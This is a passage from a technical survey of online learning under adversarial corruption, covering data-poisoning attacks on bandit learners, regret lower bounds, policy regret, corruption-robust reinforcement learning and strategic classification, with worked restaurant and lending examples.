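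Their own algorithm shortens every gradient longer than G and adds a penalty on large vectors that is just strong enough to offset the possible damage. Measured on the true gradients, its regret compared with any vector u is of order

|u|·G·(√T + k),

up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound. In a million rounds, it can therefore tolerate about 1,000 false gradients without a higher order of regret. Compared with the zero vector, its regret stays bounded by a constant whatever k is, so an operator can put a safe default setting at zero.

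This guarantee requires G and an upper bound on k as inputs. Without G, the learner may shorten uncorrupted gradients by mistake, and the version of the algorithm for unknown G has additional regret of order (|u|² + G²)k.

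## Can a learner be robust without knowing how much corruption to expect?

A learner with full feedback doesn't need to know C, because Hedge reaches the optimal rates without it. A bandit learner has a harder problem because it has to decide how often to try options that look bad, and the right frequency depends on how many of its ratings could be false. Several methods for linear bandits therefore take C as an input, although a platform will rarely know it.

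### What it costs to steer a learner

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an adversary that tries to make the learner recommend one target restaurant in almost every round. The adversary sees each recommendation and the genuine rating before it changes anything, so the corruption is strong. It leaves the target's ratings alone and lowers the ratings of every other restaurant until their averages fall just below the target's.

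The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is best. If its regret on clean data is of order log T, it tries the other restaurants only about log T times, and the adversary has to change only those ratings. If the adversary instead raised the target's ratings, it would have to change nearly T of them, because the learner would soon recommend the target in nearly every round.

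A simple learner called ε-greedy tries each restaurant once. After that, it recommends the one with the highest average rating, except that in round t it picks at random with a small probability, such as 10/t. With ten restaurants and a million rounds, it tries restaurants other than the target about 112 times. If the adversary changes each of those ratings to 0, the target keeps the highest average, provided its own first rating was above 0. The total corruption is then at most about 112, and for a billion rounds this limit rises only to about 174.

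The adversary doesn't need to know the true averages. Jun and colleagues' attack estimates them from the observed ratings, with a margin for error, and its total corruption is still of order log T. The attack also works against UCB, a standard method that gives rarely tried options a bonus.

An adversary can steer UCB with even less total change to the ratings if it can change a single rating by any amount. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total to order √(log T) by lowering a restaurant's first few ratings so far that the bonus hardly ever leads UCB to choose it again. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a million rounds, this takes a reduction of about 11, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Zuo also proved that steering ε-greedy takes a total change of order log T, because it keeps making random picks whatever the ratings are.

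Learners built for adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, explore much more. Ma and Zhou (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that an adversary can still steer any such learner that has sublinear regret, using sublinear corruption. Suppose the target restaurant's rating is always at least ρ, and the adversary changes every other restaurant's ratings to 0. Each time the learner recommends another restaurant, it loses at least ρ compared with the target, measured on the altered ratings. The learner's regret bound also holds for the altered ratings, because the bound doesn't assume anything about where ratings come from. If the bound is of order T^α, the learner can recommend other restaurants in at most order T^α/ρ rounds, and the total corruption has the same limit.

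In one of Ma and Zhou's experiments, one action always had a loss of 0.5 and the other a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the worse action 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% of the time with it. The total corruption was about 14,500.

If the target's own ratings can fall to 0, the adversary must raise them slightly as well, and the upper bound on the total corruption it needs grows to T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. Ma and Zhou also proved that an attack designed to work against every learner with regret of order T^α needs total corruption of at least order T^α against some of them. This lower bound matches the upper bound for their attack when the target's ratings stay above ρ, but the two bounds differ in the general case.

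### From an attack to an impossibility proof

These attacks are cheapest against the learners with the lowest regret. An indistinguishability argument with two possible worlds shows that this is unavoidable.

In world A, action 1 has a mean reward of 0.5, action 2 has a mean reward of 0.25, and the adversary does nothing. In world B, action 1 is the same, but action 2 has a mean reward of 0.75, and the adversary lowers the observed reward by 0.5 each time the learner tries it. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, the observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same way in both.

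Suppose the learner's regret in world A is 2,000 over a million rounds. Each try of action 2 adds 0.25 to its regret there, so it tries action 2 about 8,000 times. It does the same in world B, where the corruption totals about 4,000. But action 2 is better by 0.25 in world B, and the learner doesn't choose it in the other 992,000 rounds, so its regret there is about 248,000.

These figures are averages, but C is a strict limit on each run. An adversary with C = 8,000 can lower 16,000 rewards. By Markov's inequality, the learner tries action 2 at most 16,000 times in at least half of all runs, and its regret in those runs is at least 246,000. Its expected regret is therefore at least 123,000.

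If the learner had known that C could be 8,000, it could have tried action 2 more times than the adversary could falsify. The regret rate for known strong corruption, p√T + pC, gives 18,000 for p = 2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But in world A, more than 16,000 tries of action 2 would have led to a regret of more than 4,000, at least twice the original regret.

Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, used this argument for two features, and He and colleagues extended it to any number p of features. Their theorem covers a learner that doesn't know C and has expected regret of at most R on every clean linear problem with bounded feature vectors, a bounded θ and light-tailed noise. If R is small enough compared with T, a strong adversary with a budget of order R/p can force expected regret of order T on some problem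 of the same kind. This condition holds for large T whenever R is sublinear in T and p is fixed.

The division by p arises because the learner spreads its exploration over many actions. In the proof, p restaurants have no features in common. One has a rating of 1/4 and the others have 1/8, so on average the learner tries the others at most 8R times in total, and at least one of them at most 8R/(p − 1) times. In the second world, that restaurant's true rating is 3/8, but the adversary makes it appear to be 1/8 for the first 16R/(p − 1) tries, using 4R/(p − 1) of corruption in total. For p = 10, R = 10,000 and a million rounds, a corruption budget of about 4,400 forces an expected regret of at least 61,000.

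The proof by He and colleagues uses noiseless rewards. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) gives a version with Gaussian noise, so the result doesn't depend on that simplification.

No learner can keep R below order p√T on all clean problems. Against a learner that reaches this minimum, strong corruption of order √T can cause linear regret, whereas *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that weak corruption would have to be of order T. The same paper shows that when C is unknown, no learner can have a regret bound of the form C^α plus a power of log T under strong corruption, for any exponent α. The attacks of order log T explain why, since such a bound would stay far below T at that level of corruption. Bogunovic and colleagues' method for unknown C adds a term of order C², which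 reaches T when C reaches √T.

### Why weak corruption is different

A weak adversary can't wait for the learner to try action 2 before corrupting a round, so it would need a budget of 500,000 to falsify action 2's results in all million rounds of world B. With a budget of 4,000, it can cover 8,000 rounds. If the learner tries action 2 in a random 0.8% of all rounds, only about 64 of its roughly 8,000 tries fall in the covered rounds, which lowers the observed average of action 2 by 0.004.

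Whether a platform faces weak or strong corruption depends on how the false ratings arise. Suppose each round is one visitor, and 4,000 of a million visitors are bots. A bot can plan to give certain restaurants a 0, but it arrives without knowing which one the platform will recommend. The weak measure C∞ is then at most 4,000. An intruder who edits stored ratings can see which restaurant each rating belongs to, so 4,000 edits can do the damage of strong corruption. Jun and colleagues had this second case in mind, because in large systems separate components choose the action, collect the reward and update the learner, and someone could alter the data as it passes between them.

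### Running several assumptions at once

Under weak corruption, a learner can try several values of C at once. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) presents a general method for this called COBE. Like Lykouris and colleagues' elimination method, COBE runs several copies of a learner at different speeds, but it can use any suitable learner that takes C as an input. Each copy assumes a different limit on the corruption and learns only from its own rounds. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the limits might be 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on.

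COBE draws the copy with the lowest limit in about half of the rounds, the next in a quarter and the next in an eighth, so a copy with twice the limit is drawn half as often.

Suppose the adversary's budget is 4,000. The copy with limit 4,096 acts in an eighth of the rounds, and the adversary can't predict which, so this copy meets only about 500 units of corruption. It needs to guard against 4,096/8 = 512 units instead of 4,096. Each copy's limit multiplied by its share of the rounds is about 512, so the cautious copies don't add much more regret than the others. But the copy with limit 1,024 acts in half of the rounds and meets about 2,000 units, so the adversary may mislead it.

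To find out, COBE divides each copy's total reward by its share of the rounds, which estimates what that copy would have earned if it had acted every time. If one copy falls behind a more cautious one by more than chance and its own regret bound can explain, the lowest limit must be too low, since otherwise all the limits would be valid and all the regret bounds would hold. COBE then drops the copy with that limit and restarts with the others. If no such difference appears, every copy is earning nearly as much as one whose limit is valid, so a wrong limit does little harm.

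Wei and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. In a *tabular Markov decision process*, there are finitely many situations (states) and actions, and each round is an episode of several steps. The adversary can falsify both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of states, actions and steps, COBE's regret over T episodes is of order √T + C, where C is the sum of the largest effects of the changes in each episode.

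That was the first rate for unknown C to match the lower bound for this problem. For a million episodes and C = 10,000, it gives regret of about 11,000. Earlier methods had regret of order √(CT), which is 100,000 here, or √T + C², which exceeds the number of episodes.

If the best policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) beats the second-best by a gap Δ, an extended version reduces √T to 1/Δ whenever 1/Δ is smaller. It identifies a likely best policy, follows it most of the time, and tests the alternatives in a small share of the episodes.

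According to Kim and colleagues, this approach works only if the adversary fixes its corruption before COBE draws the copy that will act, and if the budget counts the planned changes to all actions, as C∞ does. A strong adversary might be able to tell from an action which copy chose it. It could then save all 4,000 units for the copy with the limit 4,096, which guards against only about 512 units.

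For linear bandits with weak corruption, He and colleagues note that combining COBE with their weighted least squares gives regret of order p√T + pC∞ without knowing the corruption level C∞. Kim and colleagues warn that COBE may not preserve more refined bounds. Their own algorithm, which covers outcomes such as clicks, has lower regret when the rewards are less noisy. They leave open whether a version for unknown C could also do this.

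### Choosing a level to tolerate

Under strong corruption, someone has to choose in advance how much corruption the learner should tolerate. If a platform gives He and colleagues' learner a tolerated level B in place of the actual corruption C, the learner's regret is of order p√T + pB, up to logarithmic factors, as long as C is at most B. There is no useful guarantee if C exceeds B.

For p = 10 and a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the regret bound is 20,000 if the learner tolerates 1,000 units of corruption and 110,000 if it tolerates 10,000. These bounds are the same even if every rating is genuine. Robustness doesn't change the order of the regret up to B = √T, but beyond that it increases regret even on clean data. The impossibility theorem shows that no learner can avoid this increase. To tolerate 50,000 units in the example with two worlds, a learner must try action 2 more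 than 100,000 times in world A, which adds 25,000 to its regret even though nobody is tampering.

Ma and Zhou tested the effect of the chosen level by running their attack on a robust version of Exp3 that takes an assumed budget as input. The table gives the results for a million rounds, with ordinary Exp3 in the first row.

| Assumed budget | Share of rounds in which the learner chose the target | Corruption the attack used |
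|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| 16,000 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

In every run of the robust version, the attack used more corruption than the learner had assumed, so the learner's guarantee didn't apply. Even so, assuming a larger corruption budget made the attack less successful and increased the corruption it used. But with an assumed budget of 251,000, the learner's regret bound exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing even on clean data.

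Tolerating a given level of corruption limits the learner's regret, but the adversary may have a goal other than raising regret. For example, if two restaurants are equally good, one owner may want a platform to recommend his every time. The platform would have no regret if he succeeded, so even a perfect regret guarantee would not rule this out. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend against such an adversary.

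## What if the adversary reacts to what the learner does?

Ordinary regret treats the rewards as given, but a platform's own choices can change the rewards it gets later. Suppose a restaurant platform decides each day whether to rank restaurants honestly or to sell the top places. A paid ranking always brings in 0.2 more that day, but fewer diners return the next day.

| Today's ranking | Reward after an honest day | Reward after a paid day |
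|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Paid | 1 | 0.4 |

The platform earns 0.8 a day if it ranks honestly every day and 0.4 a day if it sells the top places every day. Yet after 1,000 honest days, its ordinary regret is 200, because a paid ranking would have earned 0.2 more on each of those days. If it had sold the top places every day, its ordinary regret would have been zero, but its income would have been about half as large.

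This benchmark assumes that the platform could have sold the top places every day while diners went on reacting to honest rankings, which cannot happen. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* points out that a learner can even keep its regret low by making all the alternatives worse. If one action always causes every action to have the maximum loss in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it does badly, but no worse than any fixed action would on the same losses.

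### Policy regret

Write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t, which may now depend on all the learner's actions so far. *Policy regret* compares the learner's expected loss with the loss a fixed action would have had if the learner had played it from the start:

E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

Ordinary regret uses ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) in the second sum instead. The two kinds of regret are equal if the adversary is oblivious, because the loss then depends only on the current action. For the platform, with loss defined as 1 minus reward, honest rankings have zero policy regret and paid rankings have about 0.4 per day.

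No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the adversary permanently punishes one particular first move. Let b be an action that the learner plays in round 1 with probability q > 0. Every action has loss 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action has loss 1 if the learner started with b, and loss 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is q(T − 1), while playing any other action from the start would have led to no loss.

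With two actions, one of them is the learner's first choice at least half the time, so the adversary can force expected policy regret of about 500,000 in a million rounds. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because all actions have the same loss in every round. If the adversary doesn't know how the learner starts, it can pick b at random from K actions, and the expected policy regret is still (T − 1)/K.

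A reactive adversary can also exploit the way a particular learner works. Exp3 chooses each action with a probability it computes from past losses. Suppose the adversary does the same computation and sets each action's loss equal to that action's current probability. Exp3 then drifts towards choosing all K actions equally often and loses about 1/K per round. If the learner had instead played any single action throughout, its total loss would have been sublinear in the number of rounds.

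### Playing in blocks

The learner can achieve sublinear policy regret if the adversary has *bounded memory*, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. In the example with the diners, m = 1.

A learner can then repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and pass only the block's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are exactly what they would have been if the learner had played that action from the start.

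Only the first m rounds of each block can differ, by at most 1 each, which adds at most mT/τ over all T/τ blocks. If the bandit algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, its regret on the block averages is at most R(T/τ), or τR(T/τ) when each block counts for τ rounds. An incomplete last block adds at most τ, so

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For R(J) of order √J, the first term is of order √(τT). Longer blocks reduce the regret from changing actions, but they also give the algorithm fewer averages to learn from. With τ = T^(1/3), both main terms are of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds and m = 1, each block lasts 100 rounds and each term is about 10,000 before constants, compared with about 1,000 for ordinary regret. More generally, ordinary regret of order T^α becomes policy regret of order T^(1/(2−α)).

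The learner doesn't need to know m, but without that knowledge the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. A learner that knows m can ignore the first m losses in each block and use longer blocks, which reduces the dependence to m^(1/3).

The simplest reaction is a *switching cost*, a fixed penalty whenever the learner changes its action. Here m = 1, and the block method limits the number of penalties to T/τ. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that bandit learners facing a switching cost can't achieve regret below order T^(2/3), according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018). An adversary that remembers only one past action can therefore raise the optimal regret rate from √T to T^(2/3).

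### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

In the platform example, every strategy makes at least one kind of regret grow linearly with the number of days, T. Each honest day adds 0.2 to ordinary regret, and each paid day adds 0.4 to policy regret, apart from a small correction for the first and last days.

Arora and colleagues stated such an incompatibility between policy regret and ordinary regret as a theorem, using an adversary that remembers the learner's last two actions. If those actions differ, the learner earns 0 whatever it does next. If they are the same, it earns ½ for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. A learner that always repeats one action earns ½ per round and has zero policy regret, but its ordinary regret is T/2 because a different action would have earned 1 in every round.

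They add in their proof sketch that a learner with low ordinary regret must earn almost nothing, but the payoffs described there allow an exception. A learner that repeats the pattern a, a, b, b earns 1 and 0 alternately, an average of ½. No fixed action would have earned more on the same history, so both of its regrets are low. The platform example has no such exception, so it still shows that the two goals can conflict. Arora and colleagues also proved that the goals need not conflict if the opponent is itself a learner with its own payoffs and both sides use suitably stable algorithms.

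A fixed action can also be too weak a benchmark. Suppose diners enjoy either of two restaurants unless the platform recommended the same one the day before. Alternating between them has no loss, while recommending the same one every day has a loss of 1 on every day after the first. A learner that always recommends the same restaurant has no policy regret, although it could have avoided those losses by alternating.

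*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) compares the learner with every possible sequence of actions. This *complete policy regret* grows linearly with the number of rounds even against an oblivious adversary that tosses a coin in each round to decide which of two actions is good. Keeping the rule that turns recent actions into losses the same in every round isn't enough, because the rule may reward only one secret sequence of actions. If that sequence has 20 actions, with two choices for each, the learner has about a million possibilities to try.

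Malik and colleagues therefore assumed that an action's loss depends only on how often the learner chose it in the last m rounds, including the current one. With ten restaurants and m = 20, the learner has to estimate 200 average losses instead of one for each of 10²⁰ possible histories. Their learner has complete policy regret of order mK√T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better than order √(mKT).

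### Opponents that react to a whole policy

A network defender faces attackers who probe its defences and adapt. Neither side sees everything the other does. A *partially observable Markov game* models this as a series of episodes, each with H steps. At each step, both players get partial information about a hidden state and then act. Their actions together determine the next state. The learner's policy can depend on everything it has seen so far in the episode.

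Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proved that policy regret of order √T over T episodes is possible in such games, with other factors for the size of the problem. The result requires several assumptions:

- The opponent's behaviour in an episode depends only on the learner's last m policies, through a rule that never changes.
- Policies that look similar to the opponent provoke similar responses.
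- If two possible models of the game differ in how the hidden state evolves, the difference shows up within a short window of the learner's observations.
- The true game and the opponent's true rule are among the models the learner considers, and no model gives any possible course of an episode a probability below a fixed minimum.

The learner picks the policy with the highest reward under any model that still fits its data. It discards the first m − 1 episodes after each change of policy, because the opponent is still reacting to the previous policy. It then keeps the new policy for a number of episodes that can double from one period to the next, but stops early if the model that made the policy look good no longer fits the data. Without this test, it could follow a bad policy for order T episodes.

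This rate is better than the T^(2/3) for switching costs because the opponent's rule is fixed. Data from early episodes remain valid, so the learner doesn't have to keep switching to check whether conditions have changed. Arora's lower bound is of order √(ET), where E measures how many times a model that fits all earlier data can still be wrong about a new policy. It matches the upper bound in T and E, but not in H. The opponent in that proof doesn't react at all, so this part of the regret comes from ordinary exploration.

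Bounding the opponent's memory would not be enough by itself. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that learning in Markov games can be statistically hard even if the opponent remembers nothing and has only a small set of policies. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) shows that arbitrary opponents can force regret exponential in H if the learner can't see what they observe and do. Arora's learner can't see this information either, so its guarantee relies on the assumptions about how the opponent reacts.

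### When corruption changes where the learner goes

In a tabular Markov decision process, the learner sees the current state, and its actions determine the next one. A false reward misleads the learner about one action, while a corrupted transition also sends it to a different state, which changes what it experiences in the rest of the episode.

The elimination methods that work for bandits fail here. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of 20 actions leads to a reward. A learner that chooses randomly among the actions it hasn't ruled out finds this sequence about once in a million episodes. Until then, it has no evidence for ruling anything out. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) shows that the regret of simple elimination can grow exponentially with the episode length H.

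Optimistic learners avoid this problem by seeking out unfamiliar states. But like UCB, which also favours rarely tried options, they are easy to mislead.

Lykouris and colleagues combined the two approaches. As in their elimination method for bandits, slower copies of the learner correct faster ones. Each copy explores optimistically among the remaining actions. The copies visit different states, so a slow copy may have no data on the states where a fast one needs correcting. The method therefore schedules the copies carefully and lets each one use data the others have collected.

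If the adversary corrupts C of T episodes, the regret is of order C√T + C², ignoring logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps. The learner doesn't need C as an input. This was the first sublinear regret guarantee for settings where some transitions don't follow a fixed distribution and the learner has data only from its own episodes.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the bound to order √T + C², where C is the total size of the changes to rewards and transition probabilities. For a million episodes and C = 100, the bound falls from 110,000 to 11,000, although the two papers measure C differently.

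The method applies BARBAR's approach to whole policies instead of single arms, so a good policy can recover from early corruption. There may be an enormous number of policies, but the learner can use the same data to evaluate many of them, and the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The computation is still impractical. The regret bound of √T + C² holds even if the adversary sees each action before corrupting anything. If the adversary has to act before seeing the action and corrupts only rewards, the corruption term falls from C² to C, so corrupted transitions are the main source of the extra regret.

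Wei, Dann and Zimmert's COBE later reduced this to √T + C under weak corruption. Ye, He and colleagues (*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, 2024) proved the same order for an adversary that changes the transition probabilities after seeing the state and action. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and that the adversary can't make a transition possible if its original probability was zero. They measure corruption relative to the original probability, so raising a probability from 1% to 2% counts as one full unit. They also prove a lower bound of order HpC when p features describe the states and actions linearly.

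*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) gives regret of order √T + C even when the losses are fully adversarial, where C measures only how adversarial the transitions are. If the transitions are adversarial in every episode, C is of order T and the bound guarantees nothing.

### When every episode has adversarial transitions

According to *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026), a learner facing arbitrary losses but fixed transitions can achieve regret of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. If the adversary also chooses new transitions in every episode, the learner may not get enough information, or may have enough but be unable to process it in reasonable time.

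Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that the first obstacle exists when the learner sees only its own path. Their construction works like a combination lock with H steps. After each step, the learner is in state 0 or state 1. In every episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each step to decide which state is on the path to the reward. The right action keeps the learner on that path, and a wrong one takes it off for the rest of the episode.

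Each step has a secret bit that stays the same across episodes. The learner must play that bit in state 0 and the opposite bit in state 1, so one fixed policy wins in every episode. But the labels on the path are random, so the learner can't tell from the states it sees whether it is still on the path. It finds out only at the end whether all H actions were right, and it isn't told which ones were wrong.

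The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with 2^H arms, and its regret over T episodes is at least of order √(2^H · T), or T if that is smaller. For H = 20, the lock has about a million combinations, so a million episodes are not enough for sublinear regret. With fixed transitions, the lock would be easy, because the learner could work out step by step where each action leads.

If the learner sees all transition probabilities after each episode, it can read the combination directly. Hedge can use this information in any such problem by treating each policy as an expert. With two states and two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 2⁴⁰ policies. If the loss per episode is at most 1, Hedge's bound of √((T/2) ln N) limits regret to about 3,700 over a million episodes, but Hedge would have to track about a trillion weights, one for each policy.

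This second obstacle is also unavoidable in general. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gave the first regret bounds for adversarial transitions in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013). As Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour recount in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), they also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even with full feedback. Schlisselberg and colleagues also found that the amount of data needed depends on whether the learner sees the transitions. If it does, its regret need not be exponential in H, even when it observes only its own losses.

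*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves a similar computational limit for games. The limit holds even if the learner knows how the game works, the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, and the opponent can choose only from a known list of policies whose size is on the order of H, the number of steps in an episode. A fast learner with sublinear regret would give a fast randomized method for a standard hard problem, satisfying long lists of logical conditions.

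Learners can avoid both obstacles by settling for a less demanding benchmark. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret is of order T^(2/3) compared with the *minimax value*, the average reward that the best policy guarantees against the strongest opponent. Such a learner may fail to exploit a weak opponent, but it does almost as well as the best policy would against the strongest one.

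The adversary may instead control only part of each episode, as when one router in a network is vulnerable. If the transitions are adversarial in the same v consecutive steps of every episode, Schlisselberg and colleagues prove regret of order H√(T · S³ · A^(v+1)), leaving out lower-order terms and logarithms. This bound grows exponentially in v instead of H. Bounds based on total corruption C would be useless here, because even one fully adversarial step per episode makes C proportional to T. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the regret bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

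### Recovering from a bad move

An adversary that punishes a wrong first move forever can't be beaten, because the learner has to make that move before it has any information. Ryabko and Hutter showed in 2008 that learning is possible in the long run if the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* notes that bounded memory also allows recovery, because any action loses its influence after m rounds. Arora extends his result for games to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

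In reinforcement learning, restarting at the beginning of each episode lets the learner recover, but this isn't enough. The combination lock restarts every time and still takes exponentially many attempts, because a failed attempt doesn't reveal which action was wrong and the states on the path are different next time. The learner must also be able to use what it learned before.

A restaurant platform might meet both conditions even if disappointed diners never return, as long as new diners keep arriving and react similarly. If one bad week could permanently ruin its reputation, the platform would need to know about that danger in advance, because it couldn't recover after making the mistake.

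## What if those who supply the data seek their own gain?

Diners who stay away after a day of paid rankings want a good meal, not to harm the platform. Many people who supply a learner's data likewise have their own aims, and the learner's mistakes are at most a side effect. A learner with information about those aims can partly predict what these people will do, which it can't do with a saboteur. For example, a loan applicant has no reason to make her finances look better than they are if she would be approved anyway, or if she still couldn't reach the required standard.

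How much this helps depends on how often the same person returns. Most loan applicants face a lender once and care about a single decision, but a business partner that deals with the learner every day can accept a loss now to influence the learner's later decisions.

### Applicants who change their features

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into low, middle and high bands by their savings. Any applicant can borrow from relatives for a day and appear one band richer. Of every 1,000 applicants, 400 have low savings and would default, and 600 have middle savings and would repay.

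If the lender approves everyone who shows at least middle savings, the low-savings applicants borrow to reach that level. All 1,000 applicants then show middle savings, and 400 default. A lender that takes these reports at face value will keep its rule, because requiring high savings would seem to turn away all 1,000, including the 600 who repaid. It will therefore make 400 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, however many it sees. Requiring high savings would in fact have led to no mistakes, because the 600 good applicants would have borrowed to show high savings, while the other 400 could only have reached the middle band.

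*Strategic classification* is the theory of this problem. A *manipulation graph* has a point for every possible set of features, and an arrow from x to x′ if an applicant with true features x can present x′. In the online version, each round has four steps:

1. The learner publishes a rule.
2. The adversary chooses an applicant, with her true features and true label.
3. If the rule would refuse her but approves other features she can reach, she presents those instead.
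4. The learner sees the features she presents and her true label.

The adversary chooses only who applies, and the applicants act in their own interest. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule, with each rule's losses calculated from how applicants would have responded to it, much as in policy regret. The lender has no regret on the reports it saw, but by this measure its regret grows by 400 with every 1,000 applicants.

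### The strategic Littlestone dimension

In the realizable case, some rule in the class makes no mistakes once applicants have responded to it. Without manipulation, a deterministic learner can guarantee at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the corresponding number for strategic applicants.

The learner now gets more information from wrongly refusing an applicant than from wrongly approving one. When it wrongly refuses an applicant, it sees her true features, because she had no way to get approved. But an applicant it wrongly approves may have started from any point with an arrow to the features she presented.

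Ahmadi and colleagues therefore use mistake trees with more branches. Below a point x, one branch stands for wrongly refusing an applicant with features x. There is also a branch for each set of features that such an applicant could present, including x itself, which stands for wrongly approving someone who presents them. For every path, a single rule in the class must be able to account for all the mistakes:

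- After a wrongful refusal, the rule must approve that applicant, either directly or after she changes her features.
- After a wrongful approval, the rule must refuse at least one kind of applicant who could have presented those features.

The *strategic Littlestone dimension*, written L_G for a graph G, is the depth of the deepest such tree. If nobody can change their features, every point has two branches and L_G equals L.

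An adversary can use the tree to force L_G mistakes on any deterministic learner. At each point x, it checks whether the learner's rule refuses everything an applicant with features x could present. If so, the adversary follows the branch for a wrongful refusal. Otherwise, it follows the branch for a wrongful approval at some features that the learner's rule approves. Because a deterministic learner is predictable, the adversary can play out the whole sequence in advance and choose the wrongly approved applicants' true features only at the end of the path. It then takes a rule that accounts for the whole path and gives each of these applicants true features that this rule refuses.

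The matching learner keeps the set V of rules that can account for all mistakes so far. It approves someone presenting features x exactly when a default by that person would lower the strategic dimension of V, so every wrongful approval lowers it.

A wrongful refusal also lowers the dimension. If the learner refused an applicant with features x, it must have refused every set of features she could present, so a default at any of them would have left the dimension unchanged. If the wrongful refusal also left it unchanged, the trees for all the branches below x could be joined into one deeper than V allows, as in the proof for SOA. The learner therefore makes at most L_G mistakes.

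Manipulation can make learning easier. If every applicant can present any features, each rule in effect approves either everyone or no one. The learner finds out which is right after at most one mistake, so L_G is at most 1, even for a class with infinite L. Earlier bounds grew with the number of arrows leaving a point and were infinite in this case.

Self-interest can also make learning much harder. The following example is adapted from a construction in Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. A lender can require any one of 1,000 certificates. Reliable applicants can obtain whichever one it requires. A certain group of unreliable applicants can obtain all of them except one, and the lender doesn't know which. Each rule in the class approves the holders of one certificate. Without manipulation, L would be 1, as it is for the rules that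 each mark one type of message as spam.

With manipulation, a deterministic lender can make 999 mistakes. If it requires certificate 1, an unreliable applicant obtains it and defaults, and the lender has ruled out only that certificate. Accepting several certificates doesn't help, because the applicant presents the first one on the list that she can get. If the lender refuses everyone, the adversary sends a reliable applicant, and the lender learns nothing about the certificates by refusing her. Whenever the lender approves people without a certificate, other unreliable applicants apply.

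### What a randomized learner gains

The lender could learn the answer in a single round by approving everyone. No applicant would then need to change her features, and an unreliable applicant's true features would show which certificate she can't obtain. This doesn't help a deterministic lender, because the adversary knows when it will approve everyone and sends an applicant who reveals nothing in that round. A randomized lender can approve everyone at unpredictable times.

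For a class of N rules, Hutton and colleagues' learner approves everyone with probability q = √((ln N)/T). Otherwise, it picks a rule at random from those that have not yet been ruled out. Suppose a share δ of these rules would be wrong about the next applicant. A random pick is then wrong with probability δ, while approving everyone would reveal her true features and rule out that same share. A large chance of a mistake therefore always comes with a chance to learn a lot. The expected number of mistakes is at most

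qT + (1 − q)(ln N)/q.

For N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, that is about 519, compared with the 999 the adversary can force on a deterministic lender.

For infinite classes, let D be the largest number of alternatives open to any applicant. The table gives the rates for the realizable case, without constants.

| Learner | Mistakes the adversary can force on some problems | Mistakes that suffice |
|---|---|---|
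| Deterministic | LD | LD log D |
| Randomized | √(TL) or LD, whichever is smaller | √(TL log D) or LD log D, whichever is smaller |

The lower bound for randomized learners, the first of its kind, shows that randomizing helps by at most a logarithmic factor once T exceeds about LD². In the certificate example, L is 1 and D is about 1,000, so the larger advantage lasts for about a million applicants.

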